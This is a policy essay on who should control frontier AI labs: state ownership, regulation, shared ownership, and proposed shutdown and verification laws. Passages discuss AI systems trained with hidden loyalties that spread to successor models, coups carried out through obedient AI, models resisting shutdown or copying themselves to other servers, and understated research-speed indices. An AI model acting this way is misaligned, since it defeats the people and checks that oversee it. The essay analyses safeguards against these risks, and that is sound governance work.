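Forethought relies on policy to stop one private lab from pulling far ahead. It suggests outside oversight, cheap public access to models nearly as good as the best, and a duty to sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of the lab's best one. It thinks such measures could make a decisive lead very unlikely if governments implemented them well, but a government could also reverse all of them.

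But when the state regulates a private lab, the regulator and the developer are separate organizations, and either can take the other to court. The steel companies got their mills back from Truman by suing. In a state lab, the government would enforce rules against itself, and a president could probably get away with dismissing an inspector general who objected. So the comparison does favour several labs, mainly because their owners have their own money and lawyers, and to a lesser extent because the labs compete.

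### Three routes to a coup

People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need in three ways.

The first is to replace the people who could refuse orders. A leader might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of a private lab would have to persuade a government to put those systems in charge of something important. A president already commands the army, and if the state owned the lab, he wouldn't need a supplier's consent either. Needing that consent is a weak protection while the Pentagon can turn to another company, but state ownership of every lab would remove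 it.

Someone with enough access could also give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. That model might then pass the loyalty on to the successors it helped to build. State ownership could make this harder for a rogue engineer, since the government could vet staff and require several people to approve each change, but it would probably make it easier for the leadership. A government that buys from a private lab has a reason to test the model for hidden loyalties, whereas a state lab would be testing its own work, with fewer independent experts to catch what it missed. The danger grows as AI takes over research, because fewer people read the code. A jump in the index from 26% to 60% would mean faster progress and fewer people who might notice tampering.

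Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. As long as American labs overtake one another within weeks, no group keeps such an advantage for long. A single state lab would have no domestic competitor, and it could keep its best model to itself without losing customers.

Nobody has attempted a coup by these means, and current models probably couldn't replace an army's soldiers or a ministry's staff. The same organization published this paper and the one on centralization, so they shouldn't count as independent support for each other. But the argument about refusal doesn't depend on a particular forecast, because it holds whenever one person can get the work done without asking people who might refuse.

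### Elected officials or executives?

Lab executives already hold some of this power, and voters can't remove them. Boards and shareholders often can't either. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed CEO Sam Altman, but he returned five days later after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded but that small groups own the controlling stakes.

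The democratic case for state control is that a decision affecting everyone should belong to people the public can vote out. Elected governments must also respect constitutional rights that don't bind companies. But elections are a slow check on a secret programme. As Bostrom recounts, only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died.

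Adam Thierer, writing for R Street, a free-market think tank, rejects both outright government ownership and "soft" ownership, in which the state takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that officials would choose which firms and designs succeed, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. He also thinks the US would lose the private investment that put it ahead of other countries. For ordinary concerns about AI, he prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

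People who want the state to be able to slow AI down should worry more about his argument about favouritism than his argument about innovation, which won't persuade them. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. A government that owned a lab would be under even more pressure to protect it, including from evidence that the lab ought to stop.

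Thierer's last concern is speech. He expects officials with a stake in a lab to put pressure on it over its models' answers, much as the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. Government ownership might bring some legal protection. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment binds Amtrak, a railway company that the government created and controls, so the amendment would probably bind a state lab too. But the government is allowed to choose its own messages, and a court might treat a state model's answers as government speech.

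Unlike a president, a lab's chief executive has no police or army, so for now a president who controls a lab is more dangerous than a chief executive who runs an independent one. That would change if a lab built a model that could defeat the state's defences.

### Splitting the keys

One safeguard is to divide control among branches of government. Suppose the president, a special court, and an official answerable to Congress each held a key. In this invented example, each would decide independently, with a 60% chance of supporting a stop when it was needed and a 10% chance when it wasn't.

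| Keys required for a stop | Chance of a needed stop | Chance of an unneeded stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 94% | 27% |
| Any two | 65% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three key holders to agree to a stop prevents almost every mistaken stop but also most of the necessary ones. The same rule is attractive for decisions to use a model in policing or war, because if each holder independently had a 10% chance of approving an abuse, all three would approve it once in a thousand cases. A sensible law might therefore let one holder stop a run for two weeks, require two to extend the stop, and require all three to approve the most dangerous uses.

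The weak point is that the keyholders may not be independent of one another. One party may control the White House and Congress and have appointed most of the judges, and since 2020 the Supreme Court has widened the president's power to dismiss agency heads. The Constitution also probably bars congressional leaders from holding a key themselves. The Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't veto executive decisions except by passing a law, and in 1986 that it can't give executive power to an official whom it can remove.

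Forethought also suggests limiting what a central project may do. It could carry out only pre-training and safety tests, then share models close to the best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access, so the public would never be far behind the project. But sharing models would also spread dangerous abilities, and a project that has a pre-trained model and thousands of chips already has most of what it needs to build agents itself. Outsiders would need to see how it used those chips to know that it was keeping to the limit.

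### Ownership open to the world

Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more publicly traded companies and invite people and governments everywhere to buy shares. The host government could block unsafe products and shut down development until a company met the government's standards, but it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes. Placing data centres in several countries would make that promise harder to break. Bostrom calls this arrangement a kind of dual veto, because a dangerous project would need the consent of both the company and the government.

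He challenges the idea that a national project would be fairer. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares this with world stock ownership using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the population shares something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is *1 − p*, or about 0.96 for the American project. He puts the coefficient for stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

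The comparison works better for money than for control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares, which founders might hold, carry 1,000 each. If a company issued a billion ordinary shares and a million special ones, the founders would own 0.1% of the company but have half the votes. Bostrom stresses that these numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widespread too.

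Another objection is that the plan rewards founders and early investors for taking risks with everyone else's lives. Higher taxes could recover some of that reward, though the promise to investors limits how high taxes could go. Foreign shareholders might also doubt that an American president would keep the promise when a lab became vital to national security.

The shareholders are a bigger obstacle to stopping AI development. Bostrom wants powerful people to invest so that they'll oppose expropriation, but they would also lose money in a long halt and would probably oppose that too. He concedes that ordinary regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, and suggests placing government representatives inside the company or forming a public-private partnership. He doesn't hold his investment proposal with great conviction, and describes the status quo as an imperfect version of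 it.

### Can a body stop a lab without directing it?

The power to stop a lab's activity is different from the power to direct the lab, which lets an official choose what it builds and what its models do. A mistaken stop wastes time and money and may help a foreign rival, but the lab can usually start again. A ruler who directs a lab could use its AI to make himself impossible to remove, and nobody may be able to undo that.

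American aviation shows that a government can keep the power to stop unsafe activity without controlling an industry's business decisions. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which routes airlines flew and what they charged. Alfred Kahn became its chairman in the 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it, and helped to dismantle it. The board closed at the end of 1984, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to ground unsafe aircraft, which it had used on the DC-10 for five weeks in 1979.

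But officials who can stop a lab could also use that power to direct it. Suppose a two-week delay to the day-14 run would cost the lab $1 billion. An official could offer to let the run start on time if the lab changed how its model answered questions about the president. The lab would save money by agreeing to any demand that cost it less than $1 billion.

The wording of a veto also matters. A veto over starting a training run can only block the run, but a veto over closing a plant can force a company to keep operating it. The Trump administration used its U.S. Steel share this second way, and R Street warns that the administration could put similar pressure on AI companies. A government that could forbid a lab to withdraw a model could keep the model in use by the army against the lab's wishes.

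The worst case may be a government that can stop some labs while letting others run. If it owned one lab and could halt all the others, it could give itself exclusive access to frontier AI without building anything better. It could also switch off a model that newspapers or opposition parties relied on.

The grounds for a stop should be broad, because nobody can list every warning sign in advance. The law can instead list everything the stopping body may do in response. The body might be allowed only to read records, halt training or internal research for a few weeks, and demand a safety fix. It would have to give a court its reasons in writing and hold all labs to the same standard. Each stop would expire automatically, which would limit how much an official could extort by threatening one. The body would also need to be separate from any agency that buys or builds AI, and it shouldn't keep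 copies of the models it examines.

Bostrom describes a technical version meant to protect against expropriation. Several countries would regularly send signed messages to a company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. If there were nine countries and the machines needed four messages, any six could stop them by staying silent, but no country could use its signing key to run a model. A government in physical control of the machines might be able to remove this check, though its engineers would need time and other countries might notice.

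State ownership makes the separation especially hard to maintain, because an owner keeps every right not explicitly given to someone else. A body that doesn't own the lab can hold a narrower power, but it still needs to understand what it is stopping. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. It had always had the authority to ground the plane, but it had left much of the plane's safety assessment to Boeing's own employees.

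## Can the state get the evidence and a power to stop without owning anything?

The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing planes without owning any of Boeing. In June 2026 the US government forced two of an AI lab's frontier models offline, also without owning a share in the lab.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control order covering its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5. According to the company's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all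 of them.

The alarm seems to have come from a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to the Free Press Journal, the order followed a government review of a report. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links the order to a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department could act quickly because US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, and because the department can impose export controls by writing to a single company. Its usual authority, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most of its decisions from ordinary court review, so a company that disputes an order may struggle to get a judge to examine the evidence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the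 order an escalation in the government's use of export controls on frontier models.

The order was poorly matched to the danger. If a jailbreak made Fable 5 dangerous, it was also dangerous when Americans used it, yet American customers would have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. As worded, the order also left Anthropic's American staff free to use both models for research, so the lab could keep building a successor even though the government had stopped the product.

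The same tool might stop a training run. Labs employ many foreign researchers, and an order barring them from a particular run could make it impractical to start. But the order would exclude people by nationality, and officials wouldn't need to show that the run was dangerous.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic thanked "everyone who worked with us on redeploying the models", which suggests that the two sides had negotiated. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce". During the standoff, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying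 so, but a company that receives a letter without specifics can't fix the problem or show that there isn't one.

### Control without a purchase

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke anticipated this kind of power in their 2024 report *Soft Nationalization*. They distinguished owning a lab from controlling it, which people often confuse when they talk about nationalization. They expected the US government to gain control piece by piece as AI became more important to national security.

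The Fable 5 order supports their distinction, and so does the government's stake in Intel, where nearly 10% of the shares brought very little control. But soft nationalization may give the state power faster than knowledge. Commerce took Fable 5 away from customers without learning how much of Anthropic's research the model was doing. A government that relies on pressure also has no fixed limits on what it may demand, which is a serious problem if a president might use the labs for his own ends.

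A law could set those limits while giving officials a right to the evidence, and California has come closest to drafting one.

### California's proposal, step by step

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have outside audits and a "kill switch". The following year he signed Senate Bill 53, a milder transparency law. After this summer's attacks by AI agents, he ordered state agencies to work out stronger rules, including some he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, advised on the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which came out in mid-November. The report has no legal force until the legislature acts.

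The state would set minimum standards for safety and security. State-licensed private verifiers would turn those standards into tests and assess the large developers continuously, during training as well as before release. They would give regulators their findings unredacted, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. A lab could then keep its secrets from rivals, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report, while regulators saw the full findings.

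Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, which would help in interpreting an ambiguous index. If a lab's index jumped from 26% to 60% while its computing for automated research stayed flat, there would be reason to suspect generous grading or easier tasks, although a more efficient model could also explain this. If the computing had tripled as well, the jump would be much harder to dismiss.

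Labs would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (2026) adds that the limit would be 24 hours if a catastrophe seemed imminent. The report would also widen the definition of an incident, because SB 53 mostly covers events that have already hurt someone. Even so, a jump in research speed isn't an incident in the ordinary sense, so it might never trigger the 48-hour deadline.

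The state already has one source of evidence about internal models. According to the California Legislature's summary, SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The law exempts these assessments from public records requests. But the lab writes the assessment, and three months is a long time if research is speeding up.

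The most relevant new power, described in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would let the state cap both the development and the use of recursive self-improvement. The state would have to decide what to measure, and every choice has a weakness. If it capped an index like Anthropic's, staff would have a reason to underrate the model's contribution. It could cap computing power instead, but if the computing needed for a given amount of research halved, the lab could do twice as much research under the same cap. A compulsory waiting period before a new model may work on its successor is the easiest to check, because it depends mainly on dates, but it wouldn't restrict older models.

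The report proposes a shutdown order for emergencies. The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if it couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

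Developers would also have to prove that they could shut their models down. Their plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and cutting off access, in cooperation with cloud companies. Outside specialists would test the plans regularly to check that a model couldn't resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. When Anthropic promised to admit evaluators in September, Representative Ted Lieu said this would do little good if the company couldn't control its models, and asked its chief executive to certify that he could turn them off (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026)). California would require developers to demonstrate this, which is better than asking them to certify it.

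### Does European law reach internal models?

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. A panel of scientists can alert it to a model that may pose a serious risk. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with €60 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.8 billion.

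These powers apply only if the model is on the European market or on its way there. The Act doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on sale. Its preamble also excludes a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a model used to build next year's commercial model is essential to a product. Anthropic or OpenAI would surely disagree, and no court has settled the point.

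Europe has a better claim to information about a model that a lab intends to sell. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission's guidelines treat the developer's duties as starting with the main training run. The Commission might therefore learn of a large run before it finishes. But the Act's strongest measures concern access to the European market. A lab willing to delay selling in Europe could keep the model in-house, where it would be most useful for research.

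### What Amodei now wants from Congress

Dario Amodei has moved quickly towards accepting a government veto. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated research. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law, which also cover models that are never released.

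Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before they started training it, used it internally or released it. Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an unacceptable risk or its safeguards fell short of the standard for its level of ability. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of these powers.

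The remaining principle is a speed limit. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. If a lab finished such a model every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave its researchers only 30 days to use each model to improve the next. The wait would also give evaluators time to work, though 60 days might be too short, since METR's study of Anthropic took about 77.

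*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself. With a new model every 120 days, that would leave 106 days to use each one. Anthropic may also use the model for safety and security research during the wait, and a better way of training a model to behave can easily make it more capable too.

The company has also moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to work on safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. If that is true, this is the nearest thing so far to a lab slowing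 down as a precaution, although smaller research projects are continuing and the company can still reverse the decision.

Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His law would let officials block one model on specific grounds, not stop the whole field because it was moving too fast. Critics in Congress want more, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). With a ban, officials wouldn't have to argue over how much speed is too much, but somebody would still need the lab's evidence to judge whether the next model counted as superintelligent.

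Other federal proposals would do more to give the government evidence than to give it the power to stop AI development. In June, OpenAI proposed that CAISI, the government's testing office, become the main federal institution for measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the same plan would write several state laws into federal law and then prevent states from making their own. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress chose OpenAI's version, the federal government might gain a way to measure AI's acceleration, but California could lose the chance to act on it.

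Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act that month. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reports that people who work on AI safety disagree about whether it is good enough.

### The evaluators already inside

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with continuing access to its models and records. Anthropic's Amodei said in September that they would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic has since begun working with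 some embedded evaluators.

In practice, evaluators' access seems to be narrower. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that the labs are doing a good thing by letting evaluators in but aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised. Even a well-meaning company has to protect its intellectual property, which makes access expensive and awkward. The labs also decide which evaluators to invite.

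An embedded evaluator is the reverse of the ignorant owner in Aghion and Tirole's model. She may know exactly what the 60% means and have no right to act on it. A law could require her to report certain findings to a named official who does have that right, and forbid the lab to dismiss her for reporting them. This would cost much less than buying the lab, and it would use people who are already familiar with the records.

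### Where such a law could fail

The verifiers might be too close to the labs. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs so that they can keep working with them. Auditors can also depend on the labs for tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model belonged to the same family as those that had taken part in the attack.

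The California report suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. There is good evidence for this from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Under this system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants cut their pollution.

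Gujarat had plenty of people who could measure smoke, but very few organizations can do what METR did at Anthropic, so a state that assigned them at random would have few to choose from. Rechecking an estimate of research speed is also much harder than repeating a measurement at a chimney. Still, paying the organizations from a central fund would remove one source of pressure on them, even if only two or three qualified.

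The state also needs its own experts, at least to understand what the verifiers send. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to trust the companies, which have much of the expertise, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. The report's list of contributors shows that the state and the labs draw on the same small group of experts. One contributor has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Tino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. The state may gain experts this way as well as lose them, but it can't match the labs' pay.

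Companies can also give regulators a tidier account than the one they use themselves. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its real decisions. This supports giving verifiers access to internal records more than it supports giving up on verification, because verifiers could learn from comparing the two accounts.

Courts would get involved as soon as a stop cost real money. Anthropic waited 177 days for Judge Lin's main ruling on its designation as a supply chain risk. If a lab could keep training during a case that long, the ruling would hardly matter, because the training run would be over. Under California's plan, the lab would have to stop while the case went on, though a judge could still suspend the order within days. The outcome would also depend heavily on the standard of proof. "Compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe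 is a sensible test for switching off a model that millions of people use, but an unexplained rise in an index would almost certainly fail it. The power to limit RSI is meant for cases like that, so it needs a lower standard than the emergency power.

A federal law also has to get past the president. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects any AI bill could get a chilly response from the White House. Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and far more Republican votes in both houses to override a veto. They might do better by attaching the rules to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Trump vetoed that bill in 2020, and Congress overrode him. Even if the AI rules became law, officials chosen by the president would decide whether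 to stop, unless Congress gave that decision to somebody else.

California can pass a shutdown law without the president's signature. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it take effect immediately. The deadline for certifying the first verifiers is also January 2028, although Newsom has told agencies to move faster. The federal government would probably sue. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A lab might also argue that California has no authority to stop a computer in Texas. The state could reply that it is giving the order to a company in San Francisco.

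These laws could do little about a model that had already been copied. The California report concedes that the state would struggle to disable models running on independent servers elsewhere, and a thief abroad would ignore an order to stop. Amodei's answer is to stop sending China chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off its remote access to data centres, and protect the models better. These measures might preserve enough of a lead over China to make the risk of stopping acceptable. They would have to be in place before the theft, and buying the lab afterwards wouldn't help either.

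### Day 0 under a law instead of an owner

Each of these arrangements would treat the invented lab differently when its index jumped from 26% to 60%.

| Rules | Which outsiders learn of the 60%? | Can anyone hold back the day-14 run? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law today | Nobody has to be told | Perhaps indirectly, by barring foreign staff |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, if it asks and the model is covered | No, but it can restrict sales in Europe |
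| California's proposals | Verifiers, then the state | Yes, if the jump breaks an RSI limit |
| Amodei's proposals | Embedded evaluators and auditors | Yes, if the run poses an unacceptable risk |

Suppose California's proposals became law with two additions that the legislature could easily make. The first would require a verifier to report any large jump within 48 hours, and the second would let the state delay a run on reasonable suspicion while it checks.

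The verifier sees the new figure on day 0 and tells the state on day 2. She adds that the computing used for automated research has doubled since last quarter, so generous grading probably doesn't fully explain the figure. On day 3 the state orders the lab not to start the run. The lab sues on day 5, arguing that the index proves nothing and that a rival will overtake it. The judge reads the unredacted findings in private and lets the order stand. The verifiers finish their work around day 78. If the same jump has appeared at another lab by then, the state has the same rights there.

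It could go wrong at several points. The verifier might accept the lab's explanation and not report the jump. The judge might suspend the order on day 13. If the order didn't also cover internal research, the state might stop the run but leave thousands of copies of the current model working at the same speed. Amodei's waiting period would help with this last problem if a new model had caused the jump, because evaluators would have examined that model for two or three months before it could lead the research.

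An owner would be better placed in a few ways. She could halt the run on day 1 because something felt wrong, without having to justify it to a judge. She could have the lab's best researchers spend the next month finding out what the 60% meant, whereas a regulated lab's lawyers might advise them to answer only the questions the state had asked. She could also replace a manager who resisted and use the idle chips for safety work. A regulator can forbid the lab to use those chips for automated research, but it can't make anyone do the safety work well.
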